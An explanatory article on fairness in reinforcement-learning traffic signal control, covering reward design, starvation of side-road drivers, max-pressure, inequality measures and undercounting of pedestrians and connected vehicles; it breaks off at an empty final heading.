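# Fairness in Reinforcement-Learning Traffic Signals: Rewards, Weights and Limits

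## How a traffic signal learns from a reward, and why some drivers wait too long

A traffic signal divides the time at an intersection among streams of traffic that cannot safely cross at once. The simplest kind, fixed-time control, repeats a plan that engineers set in advance. Actuated control uses fixed rules to extend or end a green light based on the vehicles its detectors register. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) calls actuated control the prevailing practice on real roads. Adaptive control continuously adjusts the timing to observed or predicted traffic.

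Reinforcement learning is one way to build an adaptive signal. A program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and over many trials shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total reward. Nobody has to work out beforehand how to divide the green time. But the signal does whatever raises its reward, and a reward for moving traffic can leave a few people waiting a very long time. Researchers studying fairness in this field look for controllers that keep traffic moving without these long waits.

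### The intersection

An approach is one road leading into the intersection, with all its lanes. A phase is a set of movements that have green at the same time, such as the through traffic from north and south. A phase usually has to last for a minimum green, which *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) attributes to the time pedestrians need to cross. Then come a yellow and a moment when every light is red so that the intersection can empty, which together take three to six seconds. The glossary of National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* also counts the time lost at the start of each green, while the first drivers in the queue react and accelerate. Because of these losses, every change of phase reduces the intersection's capacity.

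The queue is the line of road users waiting to go, and throughput is the number who get through in a given period. When the light stays green and a queue is waiting, vehicles leave a lane at a steady maximum rate called the saturation flow. *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing* (Levin, 2023) gives an example of 1,800 vehicles an hour, or one every two seconds. Two conflicting movements that each have this saturation flow must share the green, so no signal can serve more than 1,800 vehicles an hour between them. Demand above what the intersection can serve is called oversaturation. Queues then grow under any signal control, which can only change who waits. According to FHWA, the US federal highway agency, the measured delay also comes to depend on the length of the measurement period.

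### State, action, reward and return

A reinforcement-learning traffic signal might pick a phase every few seconds. Before each choice, it receives a description of the traffic, called the state. The phase it picks is the action. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from the state. It is often a neural network, which training adjusts.

*Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), for example, describes a controller trained for a single four-road intersection. Its state contains the distance and speed of each vehicle within 150 metres, the last phase chosen, and the number of seconds since each phase last had green. Every second, the controller chooses one of four phases. If it picks the current phase, the green continues for another second. If it picks a different one, the signal first goes through three seconds of yellow and two of all-red. The controller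 is trained in SUMO, a traffic simulator, so a bad policy doesn't delay real drivers.

The policy aims at the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 per second, a reward one minute away counts about 55 percent as much as an immediate one. Changing phase reduces throughput immediately and brings benefits only later, so a lower discount factor makes changing look worse.

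Because of the lost seconds, a decision to change phase takes six seconds in this set-up, while a decision to stay takes one. A program that discounts reward once per decision treats the two as equally long, so each phase change lets the signal collect five extra seconds of reward without further discounting. Yan and colleagues discounted by elapsed seconds instead. The versions they trained without this correction had trouble learning a workable policy in both light and heavy traffic.

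### Why the reward is seldom travel time

Most designers want short journeys, but travel time is hard to use as a reward. A vehicle's travel time is known only when its trip ends, and by then, as Wei and colleagues observe, several signals may each have taken many actions. It is then hard to tell which actions helped. Travel time also depends on things outside the signal's control, such as how fast traffic moves on an open road. *Back to Basics* (2021) adds that the average over all vehicles is available only after a simulated run ends, so the program would have to learn from one number covering every decision in the run.

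Designers therefore reward something they can measure straight after an action. The common stand-ins are queue length and waiting time (both with a minus sign, so that less is better), throughput, and pressure, which compares traffic on the roads into an intersection with traffic on the roads out of it. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of learning signals at several intersections. About a dozen of these rewarded queue length alone, and five combined it with waiting time. Only two considered pedestrians.

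A good argument for using queue length in the reward is its link to total travel time. Adding up the number of vehicles present in every second gives the total travel time, because each vehicle is counted once for every second it spends there. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) derives a version of this result for a simplified intersection, where the policy with the shortest average queue also gives the shortest average travel time. But the sum doesn't show how the waiting is divided among drivers. Sixty seconds of waiting add the same amount whether sixty drivers wait one second each or one driver waits all sixty.

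The choice of stand-in reward matters even when efficiency is the only goal. *LightSim* (2026), which presents a lightweight simulator, compares controllers trained on different rewards and scores them all by the queues they left, where a score nearer zero is better. Training on pressure left shorter queues (−16,762) than training on queue length itself (−25,099) or on throughput (−41,435).

A reward based on waiting time depends on how waiting time is defined. Researchers generally define it as the number of seconds a road user has been held at the signal, but Wei and colleagues found that some studies count from when the vehicle enters the network and others from when it last moved. Under the second definition, a driver's waiting time resets to zero when they creep forward by one car length.

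### Max-pressure

Learning signals have a strong competitor that does not learn at all. Max-pressure came into traffic control from communication networks in 2012 and 2013, and when Yan and colleagues wrote in 2020, they reported that earlier learning methods had failed to beat it. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set the rule out in three steps:

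1. For each movement, take the number of vehicles waiting to make it and subtract the number on the road they would enter, weighted by the share of traffic that turns each way at the next intersection.
2. Multiply each difference by the movement's saturation flow, and add up the results for all the movements in a phase. The total is the pressure of that phase.
3. Give green to the phase with the highest pressure, and repeat at the next interval.

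Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north or south, with 9 on the roads beyond, and 6 are waiting to go east or west, with 1 beyond. If the saturation flows are equal, the pressures are in a ratio of 3 to 5. The east–west phase gets the green despite its shorter queue because there are fewer cars on the roads ahead.

The max-pressure rule is attractive because it provably keeps queues from growing without end whenever any signal plan could, using only counts from neighbouring roads and no forecast of demand. The classical proof assumes that queues take up no space, and early versions left out the time lost at each signal change. Levin stresses that the theorem also does not cover demand that no signal could serve and gives no guarantee about delay.

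Keeping the average queue bounded also doesn't limit how long any one driver waits. Suppose the main road's pressure stays around ten and a car arrives on the side road every three minutes. With equal saturation flows and clear exits, the side road needs about ten cars to get a green, and by then the first car has waited close to thirty minutes. *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay* (2022) identifies this drawback in the original max-pressure rule, under which the delay for a movement with little traffic can be arbitrarily large. Levin also worries that drivers who are repeatedly skipped may decide the signal is broken and run the red light.

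### The car on the side road

A learned controller can do worse. Yan and colleagues describe a case in which one lane has a green light and a queue that never runs out, while a single car waits at a red light in another lane. Suppose one car from the queue crosses every two seconds, each phase change takes five seconds, and the reward is throughput, with one point per car.

If the signal keeps the main road green for a minute, 30 cars cross, at seconds 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 58. If it instead starts to change at second 0, then under the most favourable assumptions the first main-road car still crosses on the yellow. The side road turns green at second 5, and the waiting car leaves at once. At second 6 the signal begins to change back, and from second 11 main-road cars cross at the full rate again, at seconds 11, 13 and so on up to 59.

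| | Hold the main-road green | Release the side-road car |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road cars served in 60 s | 30 | 26 |
| Side-road cars served in 60 s | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 27 |
| Return over unlimited time, γ = 0.99 per second | 50.3 | 46.9 |

Releasing one car keeps three others from getting through the intersection (3.5 before rounding to whole cars). In real traffic the number would be higher, because a stopped queue takes time to return to full flow.

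The last row of the table follows from two expressions. Holding the green forever is worth 1/(1 − γ²), from one point every two seconds. Releasing the car and then holding the green is worth 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹¹/(1 − γ²). The first is larger for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so adjusting γ will not get the car a green. The car's waiting time appears in neither expression, so the comparison is the same after ten minutes as after ten seconds. A controller that maximises this return will therefore keep the car waiting at every decision while the main road stays saturated. This is called starvation, in which a road user or approach goes without green for very long because serving others earns more reward.

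Other cars waiting on the side road do not help the driver much. Whether there are five or fifty, they leave two seconds apart, just as main-road cars do, so they use the green no better, and the signal never makes up the three and a half cars lost in changing back and forth. A reward based on the number of vehicles present has the same flaw, since every vehicle adds the same amount to it however long it has waited.

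The problem mostly disappears in light traffic. The main-road queue empties, a green light that no car uses earns no reward, and the signal changes. Yan and colleagues compared a controller trained on plain throughput with one whose reward for each car grew with that car's travel time. They measured how long the vehicles still stuck at the end of a run had been there. By that measure, the plain version did better at 500 to 1,500 vehicles an hour and worse at 4,500 to 5,500, so a throughput reward can look harmless in a test with little traffic. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) offers one way to measure starvation in heavy traffic, as the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach exceeds 60 seconds.

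### Biased influence

The throughput reward is an example of a biased influence, which is any reward term, weight or measurement that makes the controller favour some road users at the expense of others. "Biased" is neutral here, since nearly everyone wants signals to favour ambulances.

The pull towards heavy flows is the most common and the least deliberate, because it comes from simply adding up vehicles. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two cars wait on the north–south road and one on the east–west road. The trained signal serves the two because releasing more pressure earns more reward. The paper argues that the signal should serve the east–west road instead when four more cars are about to arrive there, so the single car gets its green because others are about to join it. Some later forms of max-pressure pull the other way, towards vehicles that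 have waited a long time. They count all the delay that vehicles have built up since entering the road, so a neglected approach gains weight over time.

Buses gain when the reward counts people. Zhang and colleagues penalise their controller for the number of delayed travellers, whether on foot, in cars or on public transport, so a bus carrying forty people counts as much as forty cars carrying only a driver. Weights can also introduce a preference that would be hard to defend on its own. Al Asif and colleagues describe a max-pressure variant that favours trucks and buses to cut emissions. It reduced both emissions and total travel time, but its designers conceded that it gives better service to the more polluting vehicles. Emergency vehicles are usually exempt from such trade-offs. The glossary from National Academies Press distinguishes relative from absolute priority, and an ambulance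 with absolute priority does not compete with a queue.

Measurement is the cause of long waits that designers most easily overlook. A controller that relies on vehicles reporting their own position gives no weight to drivers whose cars send nothing, or to pedestrians whom no sensor detects. The reward also depends on which delays are counted. On a corridor of seven intersections in Atlanta, *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only the delay at the current intersection. If the reward had included delay from earlier intersections, main-road traffic would have arrived with delay already accumulated and taken green time from the side streets. Averages can also mislead. Early in training, Yan and colleagues saw policies that held one phase all the time and still produced short average travel times, because the average left out vehicles that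 never got through.

A designer can combine these influences in a weighted reward, which multiplies each measure by a chosen weight and adds the results. Wei and colleagues found in 2019 that this was common practice, but that there was no principled way to choose the weights. The designer can also keep some requirements out of the reward and state them as constraints, each of which holds a measured quantity within a limit, such as 60 seconds of waiting. For the car on the side road, using a weighted reward means deciding how many seconds of one driver's time are worth as much as letting three and a half other cars through. A 60-second limit sets the longest wait instead, regardless of how much throughput is lost. If one car a minute needs releasing, the intersection loses about 12 percent of its throughput.

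## Deciding whom to treat fairly and how to measure it

A 60-second limit on waiting could apply to every vehicle, every pedestrian, or the average wait on each approach, and a signal can meet one of these limits while breaking another. A designer therefore has to choose whom to compare before writing a fair reward or a constraint. The designer also needs a way to combine hundreds of waits into one number for ranking two controllers.

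### Vehicles, roads, people and neighbourhoods

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (Raeis and Leon-Garcia, 2021) separates fairness between vehicles from fairness between flows. Fairness between vehicles means that few drivers wait very long, whichever road they are on. Fairness between flows means that each direction of traffic gets its agreed share of the intersection.

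Designers can also count people, which moves green time towards full buses, or compare modes of travel, such as driving and walking. In a network, they can compare intersections, since a controller can shorten the queue at one by holding cars back at another. They can compare neighbourhoods too, but *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Fair and Efficient Urban Traffic Optimization* (2025) reports that nobody had studied fairness at that level in real-time traffic management. Earlier work on neighbourhoods dealt with planning and infrastructure.

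Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish societal from non-societal fairness. Societal fairness concerns people treated worse because of their race, gender, age or another protected attribute, while non-societal fairness concerns sharing a resource, such as network capacity, under a stated rule. Research on fair signals has mostly been about sharing green time. Comparing neighbourhoods would also raise the societal question, because the residents along a neglected side road may be poorer or older than the drivers passing by.

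### A controller that counts travellers

A controller built by Zhang and colleagues shows that the choice of level can change who waits. They simulated three intersections on Elgin Street in Melbourne, with cars, buses and pedestrians. The controller receives each vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and number of occupants, and the number of pedestrians waiting at each crossing. It then chooses a total length for the next two phases, between 30 and 70 seconds, that applies to all three intersections, and decides how to split that time between the two phases at each intersection.

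The reward penalises the number of delayed travellers, giving each person a weight of one. People in a vehicle count as delayed when it moves slower than 5 km/h, and pedestrians count as delayed while they wait to cross.

Zhang and colleagues ran each of seven traffic scenarios 20 times and added up all travellers' delay in person-seconds. In six scenarios, the total under their controller was at least 10 percent lower than under the best competing controller, excluding a close variant of their own design. In the seventh, where demand was close to the road's capacity, it was 2.75 percent lower. The table shows two of the scenarios. MASAC, CMRM and MAA2C are competing learned controllers.

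| Scenario and controller | Average delay per vehicle | Average wait per pedestrian | Total delay (million person-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon school traffic: traveller-counting | 79 s | 86 s | 1.33 |
| Afternoon school traffic: MASAC | 135 s | 73 s | 2.06 |
| Afternoon school traffic: CMRM | 166 s | 56 s | 2.39 |
| Afternoon school traffic: fixed-time plan | 257 s | 349 s | 3.44 |
| Near saturation: traveller-counting | 192 s | 63 s | 3.30 |
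| Near saturation: MAA2C | 218 s | 42 s | 3.39 |

Pedestrians did far better under this controller than under the fixed-time plan, but worse than under several of the learned controllers. Near saturation, the average pedestrian waited one and a half times as long as under MAA2C, while total delay was 2.75 percent lower. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because vehicle users greatly outnumber pedestrians. If each person counts once, a phase that releases thirty people in cars ranks above one that releases four people on foot. The controller is fair to individuals in that it gives everyone's delay equal weight, but pedestrians as a group wait longer.

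Like the rewards based on vehicle counts that can cause starvation, this reward gives no extra weight to someone who has already waited a long time. The published results are totals and averages, and don't include the longest wait or any measure of how unevenly travellers waited. They support the claim that fewer people were delayed at any moment, but they can't show whether a few people waited very long.

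### Measuring how unequal the waits are

Researchers use several measures to compare individual waits:

- The maximum wait is the longest wait of any road user.
- The 95th percentile is the wait that 95 percent of road users do not exceed.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean wait. Its square root is the standard deviation.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.
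- Jain's index comes from research on communication networks. For N waits w₁ to w_N, it is

J = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)² / (N × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²))

Jain's index is 1 when all waits are equal and 1/N when one of N people does all the waiting. It gives the same information as the coefficient of variation, because J = 1/(1 + CV²). Some studies instead use the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is the average gap between two randomly drawn waits divided by twice the mean wait, and it is 0 when all waits are equal.

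Ten drivers arrive at each of three signals. At signal (a), nine wait 10 seconds and one waits 110. At signal (b), five do not wait and five wait 40 seconds. At signal (c), all ten wait 120 seconds.

| Measure | (a) nine wait 10 s, one 110 s | (b) five wait 0 s, five 40 s | (c) all wait 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 20 s | 20 s | 120 s |
| Maximum wait | 110 s | 40 s | 120 s |
| 95th percentile | 110 s | 40 s | 120 s |
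| Variance | 900 s² | 400 s² | 0 s² |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Jain's index | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |

The mean is the same for (a) and (b), so it does not show that one driver waited 110 seconds. On most of the other measures, (b) does better. The Gini coefficient is an exception, although it is meant to measure equality, as Jain's index is. Jain's index squares each wait, so the 110-second wait dominates the result. The Gini coefficient does not square the waits, so the split at (b) between drivers who wait and drivers who don't has more effect.

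Signal (c) is perfectly equal by every measure of spread, yet each of its drivers waits longer than the driver who waits longest at (a). Raeis and Leon-Garcia warn that a high Jain's index is not necessarily desirable, because making everyone wait equally can reduce throughput. The index can even fall when some drivers wait less and nobody waits longer. If ten drivers all wait 40 seconds, it is 1. If the signal then lets five of them through immediately without delaying the others, it drops to 0.5.

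Percentiles and maximums are measured in seconds, which makes them easier to turn into a limit, but they have drawbacks too. Among 1,000 drivers, the 50 longest waits could grow indefinitely without changing the 95th percentile. With only ten drivers, the 95th percentile depends on how it is calculated. In the table it is the longest of the ten waits, but a common method that interpolates between the two longest gives 65 seconds for (a).

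The maximum delay covers everyone, but it depends on a single vehicle and so varies a lot from run to run. A maximum reported from only a few runs may reflect chance. In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) simulated five controllers 20 times each on a main road with five intersections in Esslingen, Germany. Their baseline imitated SCOOT and SCATS, two adaptive systems that hundreds of cities use. With this baseline, the maximum delay averaged 878 seconds, with a standard deviation of 323 seconds between runs, while the Gini coefficient averaged 0.51, with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

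### Fair shares between roads

For fairness between flows, Raeis and Leon-Garcia borrow another idea from computer networks, in which each stream of data gets service in proportion to a weight fixed in advance. For a north–south and a west–east flow, the ideal is

T_NS / φ_NS = T_WE / φ_WE

Here T is the number of vehicles that cross during any period when both roads have traffic, and φ is the weight of each flow. With a weight of 1.5 for the main road and 1 for the side road, three main-road cars cross for every two from the side road. A signal cannot match this ratio exactly, because only one flow moves at a time and each green has a minimum length, so in practice the aim is to keep the gap between the two sides small. When one road is empty, the other can use its share.

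Proportional service keeps a surge on one road from disrupting traffic on another. Raeis and Leon-Garcia tested a controller trained to provide it. In the test, side-road traffic rose from 0.1 to 0.25 vehicles a second for 500 seconds out of every 2,000. Main-road throughput stayed steady, whereas under max-pressure it fluctuated with the side-road traffic. Average waits were also shorter on both roads than under max-pressure. Guaranteed service also prevents starvation, which removes some of the longest individual waits.

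When demand exceeds capacity, however, proportional service can conflict with equal waits. Suppose an intersection can serve 25 cars a minute, and for ten minutes 15 cars a minute arrive on each road. With weights of 3 to 2, the main road gets 15 crossings a minute and builds no queue. The side road gets 10, so after ten minutes it has a queue of 50 cars, and the last driver in it will wait five minutes. Equal waits would require 12.5 crossings a minute for each road. Each would then end with a queue of 25 cars and a two-minute wait for the last driver. The intersection serves the same number of cars either way, but the weights change how long drivers on each road wait.

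### No agreed definition

Raeis and Leon-Garcia observed in 2021 that traffic control has no standard measure of fairness, so they used several. Five years later, Riehl and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies of fair signals and found little agreement on how to measure fairness. The studies variously used the standard deviation of delays or travel times, the longest delay, the coefficient of variation, the equality of queues, and the average delay of public transport. Most followed a single idea of fairness.

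The choice of measure can decide which controller ranks best. Riehl and colleagues tested two changes to their baseline. The first considers accumulated waiting on the opposing roads when setting green times. The second can shorten the current green when a vehicle arrives at a red light and would otherwise face a long wait. The first gave the lower average delay (114 seconds against 129), while the second gave the slightly lower Gini coefficient (0.496 against 0.499). The second also had the lower maximum delay (808 seconds against 852), but the variation between runs is too large for that difference to mean much.

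Riehl and colleagues conclude that taking accumulated waiting into account reduced the disadvantage of drivers who start on side roads, but only their average delays support this. The average gap to main-road drivers shrank from 6 seconds to 2. Median delays fell from 138 to 129 seconds for side-road drivers and from 115 to 98 for main-road drivers, so both groups gained but the gap widened. The medians may be more reliable, because the two groups' averages of 143 and 144 seconds do not fit the overall average of 114 that the paper gives for the same controller.

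The wider field of fair reinforcement learning has not agreed on what fairness means or how to measure it either. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Reuel and Ma (2024) describe at least eight families of definitions and list the large number of competing definitions among the field's main difficulties. Two of the works they cover start from the same three principles, but one balances the several objectives of a single controller while the other balances users. Fairness measures vary as much across the applications surveyed by Gajane and colleagues. For instance, researchers on face recognition used the standard deviation of their results across races, while researchers on mobile networks used the data rate at the 5th percentile of users.

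Some of these definitions would help little at an intersection. Under one that Reuel and Ma trace to 2017, a learning program is fair if it favours one action over another only when the favoured action has the higher long-run return. With a throughput reward, keeping the light green for a saturated main road forever has the higher return, so this definition permits starvation.

Other definitions would rule out some of the odd results above. Under efficiency, one of the three principles that Reuel and Ma describe, an outcome that everyone likes at least as much as another should be preferred. This principle would rank signal (a) above (c), which Jain's index alone would not. Designers can build such principles into a reward, for example by giving extra weight to whoever is worst off.

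### Pedestrians whom the signal does not count

All these measures require knowing how long each person has waited. The Melbourne simulator supplied the number of people in every car and at every crossing, but real signals usually have much less information. Detectors in the road register vehicles, while pedestrians typically press a button. Levinson (2026), in *Testing Pedestrian Flow and Delay Estimation from First-Actuation Latency*, explains that systems such as SCATS record the time of the first press. People who arrive after that normally add nothing to the record, so it is the same for one person as for thirty.

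When pedestrians are undercounted, a controller that minimises recorded waiting will give them too little green, even if its reward treats them as equals. WalkSydney's *Pedestrians count / Count pedestrians* (2019) complained that some Sydney intersections gave pedestrians six seconds of walk time every two minutes, and blamed this largely on the lack of systematic counts. It proposed estimating the number of pedestrians from the first press of the crossing button, so that signals could minimise delay for people rather than vehicles.

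Levinson tested a method of this kind. It rests on the observation that the first press tends to come sooner at a busy crossing:

1. For each signal cycle, measure the seconds from the start of the flashing "don't walk" signal to the first press. If nobody presses, take the whole period until the next walk signal.
2. Divide the number of cycles with a press by the sum of all these seconds. If people arrive independently and at a steady rate, the result estimates how many arrivals there are per second.
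3. Multiply by the total time observed, and then by a correction factor, because people arrive in groups and some never press the button.

Suppose that in eight cycles the first press comes after 20 seconds on average, and in two further cycles nobody presses for 90 seconds. The estimated rate is 8/(160 + 180) per second, or about 85 arrivals an hour. Multiplying by Levinson's correction factor of 2.2 gives about 186 people an hour.

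The factor came from observers' records of 1,744 pedestrians at 11 Sydney intersections in August 2022. Levinson divided the records into 14 cases, each covering one crossing direction, and predicted each case with a factor calculated from the other 13. The estimates were off by 23.9 percent on average. A separate set of video recordings of 2,003 pedestrians at three intersections gave nearly the same average factor and an error of 22.4 percent. When Levinson applied the factor from the observers' records directly to the videos, the predicted total was only 3.1 percent too high.

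The correct factor ranged from 1.35 to 3.21 in individual cases, so the method is much better at estimating a total over many crossings than the number at any single one. The close match between the two averages is also less reassuring because the corrections had different causes. Missing presses accounted for more of the correction in the videos than in the manual records, and other differences between the model and reality accounted for less. All the data came from Sydney, and the manual records were from around midday, so the factor may not hold elsewhere or at rush hour.

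Levinson also estimated that people in the videos waited 8.5 hours in total, compared with 12.9 hours if everyone had waited for the walk signal. The total was lower mainly because 666 people crossed before the signal. A controller trained on observed delay would count these risky crossings as an improvement. It could also learn to neglect crossings where people have stopped waiting for the signal.

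Cameras offer a more direct remedy. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* describes a trial at Manly in Sydney, where thermal cameras measure the crowd waiting to cross and pass the result to the signal system. According to SCATS documentation, the walk time is 6 seconds when the crowd fills less than 8 percent of the measured area, and rises in steps to 15 seconds above 27 percent.

### Drivers missing from connected-vehicle data

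Vehicles can go uncounted too, especially when a controller relies on data from connected vehicles, which transmit their own position and speed. *Assessing Connected Vehicle Data Coverage on New Jersey Roadways* (2022) compared 17 billion records from these vehicles with traffic counts from 46 permanent stations. On average, connected vehicles made up between 2.4 and 4.5 percent of daytime traffic.

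At that level, a controller can easily miss a quiet side road. If 3 percent of cars are connected and they mix randomly with the rest, a queue of five cars contains no connected car 86 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a queue of forty. A controller that reacts only to the cars it currently detects would therefore overlook the side road most often, adding to the bias towards heavy flows. Collecting data over many cycles reduces the problem but makes the signal respond more slowly.

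Connected vehicles are also not a representative sample of traffic, according to the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS). They are scarcer where people drive older cars and more common where buyers prefer the makes that carry the equipment, and not all manufacturers resell their data. Earlier research reviewed in the New Jersey study, however, found connected vehicles spread fairly evenly across different roads. Some groups of drivers could still be underrepresented, since old and new cars can use the same road.

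Ricord (2023), in *Quantifying Equity and Equity Biases in Transportation and Data*, uses the term "equity bias" for data that under-represent groups such as low-income communities and so lead to worse outcomes for them. Ricord tested a way of measuring this bias on toll records from Washington State. Neither Ricord nor BTS measured how missing drivers affect waiting times at an intersection, so there is less direct evidence for signals. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (2025) found in GPS records of people's movements that the link between demographics and missing data varied substantially from city to city, so a correction that works in one city could misjudge who is missing in another.

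## Putting waiting times into the reward

Once a signal can measure or estimate how long each driver has waited, its designer can penalize long waits in the reward. The penalty has to be larger for the sixtieth second of a wait than for the first, because a plain total of waiting time does not show how the waiting is divided among drivers.

### A penalty that grows with each second

Raeis and Leon-Garcia designed a reward that subtracts a penalty for every waiting vehicle in every second. For a vehicle that has waited d seconds so far, the penalty is

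1 + α(2d − 1)

where α is a number that the designer chooses. The formula uses the wait so far, which is available at every step, unlike the final wait.

To find the cost of a complete wait of w seconds, add up the penalties from second 1 to second w. The ones come to w. The rest is α times 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2w − 1), and the first w odd numbers always add up to w². Each vehicle therefore costs

w + αw²

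With α = 0, the penalty is 60 for one driver who waits 60 seconds, and also 60 in total for six drivers who wait 10 seconds each. With α = 2, the penalty is 60 + 2 × 3,600 = 7,260 for the single driver and 6 × (10 + 2 × 100) = 1,260 for the six.

Unlike Jain's index, this sum does not favour waits that are equal but long. With α = 2, ten drivers who each wait 120 seconds produce a total penalty of 289,200. If nine of them wait 10 seconds and one waits 110, the total is 26,200. But the sum is exact only if every second is weighted equally. Discounting shrinks the later penalties, which are the largest in a long wait, so it weakens the protection against long waits.

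The squared term can also raise the average wait. Suppose a controller has two ways of serving eleven drivers. Under plan A, ten wait 5 seconds and one waits 120. Under plan B, ten wait 15 seconds and one waits 60. Plan B halves the longest wait but raises the average from 15.5 to 19.1 seconds. With α = 0 the controller picks plan A, and with any α above about 0.0045 it picks plan B.

That threshold is far below 2, the only value above zero for which Raeis and Leon-Garcia report results. Most of the useful range of α lies between the two settings:

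| α | Cost of a 60-second wait | Cost of a 10-second wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 132 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 420 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 7,260 | 210 | 34.6 |

The ratio never exceeds 36, the ratio of the squares, however large α becomes. At α = 2, the controller is already minimising almost nothing but squared waits.

Measuring each wait directly would take good sensors, so Raeis and Leon-Garcia also show how to estimate waiting by adding up the queue length in every second of a red light. Their procedure restarts this count whenever the phase changes. The estimate therefore leaves out the earlier wait of any driver who fails to get through on one green, though in heavy traffic these drivers most need that wait counted.

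They tested the reward in SUMO on a three-lane main road crossing a two-lane side road. Main-road cars arrived at a steady average rate, and side-road cars came in bursts. The signal had two phases, each with at least seven seconds of green. The controller trained for 400 simulated episodes. An episode ended early if queues passed 100 vehicles, because an untrained controller learns little from a jam it cannot clear.

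By the end of training, the version with α = 2 had much lower 95th-percentile and maximum waits than the version with α = 0. Raeis and Leon-Garcia then compared it with max-pressure and with a self-organising signal, which follows hand-written rules. This signal changes phase only when the minimum green time has passed, enough vehicles are waiting at the red light, and the number approaching the green falls within a set range.

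On the main road, the learned controller had the lowest maximum wait. The self-organising signal let more main-road cars through without any wait, but it also made more of them wait very long. On the side road, the learned controller and max-pressure did best, and the self-organising signal's longest waits were much longer than theirs. The comparison between α = 0 and α = 2 covers only the long waits, so it does not show how much the squared term added to the average.

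### A penalty for unequal shares

For fairness between roads, Raeis and Leon-Garcia use a different reward:

reward = −(vehicles in all queues) − β|δ|

Here δ is the running gap between the two roads' throughputs, each divided by its agreed weight. It changes only while both roads have traffic within 40 metres of the intersection. Because the gap carries over from second to second, neglecting a road keeps reducing the reward until that road has caught up. The state includes δ, so the policy can respond to an imbalance that built up minutes earlier.

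In the test, β was 0.01, and the weights roughly matched average demand on the two roads. At that setting, a gap of 100 weighted vehicles adds the same penalty per second as one extra car in a queue. Such a small β can still matter because the penalty recurs every second.

Under the self-organising signal, as under max-pressure, surges on the side road disturbed the main road, and average waits on both roads were longer than under the learned controller. Fairness thus appeared not to lengthen average waits, but neither of the other two controllers learns. Without a version trained at β = 0, the shorter waits could come from learning rather than from the fairness term.

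### Paying more for cars that have waited

Yan and colleagues put the travel time into a payment instead of a penalty. When a car passes the light, the controller earns

T^η

where T is the number of seconds since the car came within range and η, which they call the equity factor, is the designer's choice. With η = 0 every car earns 1, which is the plain throughput reward. With η = 1 a car earns its full travel time. With η = 0.25 a car earns 2 after 16 seconds and 4 after 256 seconds, so the payment grows ever more slowly, whereas the squared penalty grows ever faster. They also tried raising η to the power of T, but the controllers trained on T^η learned better policies.

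A reward that rises with travel time gives the controller an incentive to keep cars waiting. Only discounting counteracts this, by making later rewards worth less, so η must stay below a certain bound.

To find that bound, take a single car with a travel time of τ seconds and no other traffic. Releasing it now earns τ^η. Releasing it one second later earns (τ + 1)^η, which the discount factor γ reduces to γ(τ + 1)^η. The immediate payment must be larger:

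τ^η > γ(τ + 1)^η

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(τ/(τ + 1)), which is negative, gives

η < ln γ / ln(τ/(τ + 1))

A car needs about 11 seconds to cover 150 metres at 50 km/h. With γ = 0.99 per second, the bound on η for a car that has just reached the light is 0.116. For a car with a travel time of 60 seconds it is 0.61, so the newly arrived car sets the limit. If the designer sets η = 1 despite this bound, the controller gets the most reward by holding a lone car at an empty intersection until its travel time reaches about 99 seconds.

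The equity factor must also be large enough to prevent starvation. Return to the car on the side road, with a saturated main road that sends one car across every two seconds and five lost seconds at each phase change. Let F be the travel time of a car that never has to stop. Holding the main-road green forever is worth

F^η / (1 − γ²)

Releasing the waiting car is worth at most

F^η + τ^η γ⁵ + (F + 11)^η γ¹¹ / (1 − γ²)

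The first part comes from one main-road car that crosses on the yellow, and the middle part from the waiting car. The last part comes from all the main-road cars that follow, each of which arrives 11 seconds later and so earns a little more. Yan and colleagues require that releasing the waiting car be worth more than holding the green once τ is long enough.

With F = 11 seconds and γ = 0.99, small changes in η have a very large effect:

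| η | Travel time at which releasing the car beats never releasing it |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 0.09 | about 10 minutes |
| 0.095 | about 2 minutes |
| 0.1 | 24 seconds |

Much of this effect comes from the main road, because the equity factor also reduces the loss from stopping traffic there to let the waiting driver through. At η = 0, the 11-second interruption reduces the value of all later main-road traffic by 10 percent. At η = 0.1, it reduces it by only 4 percent, because the delayed cars add more reward when they finally cross.

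Yan and colleagues call their bounds on η rough, and the usable range also depends on the discount factor γ. They chose η = 0.25, which meets the lone-car bound for a newly arrived car only if γ is below about 0.98.

### Results in light and heavy traffic

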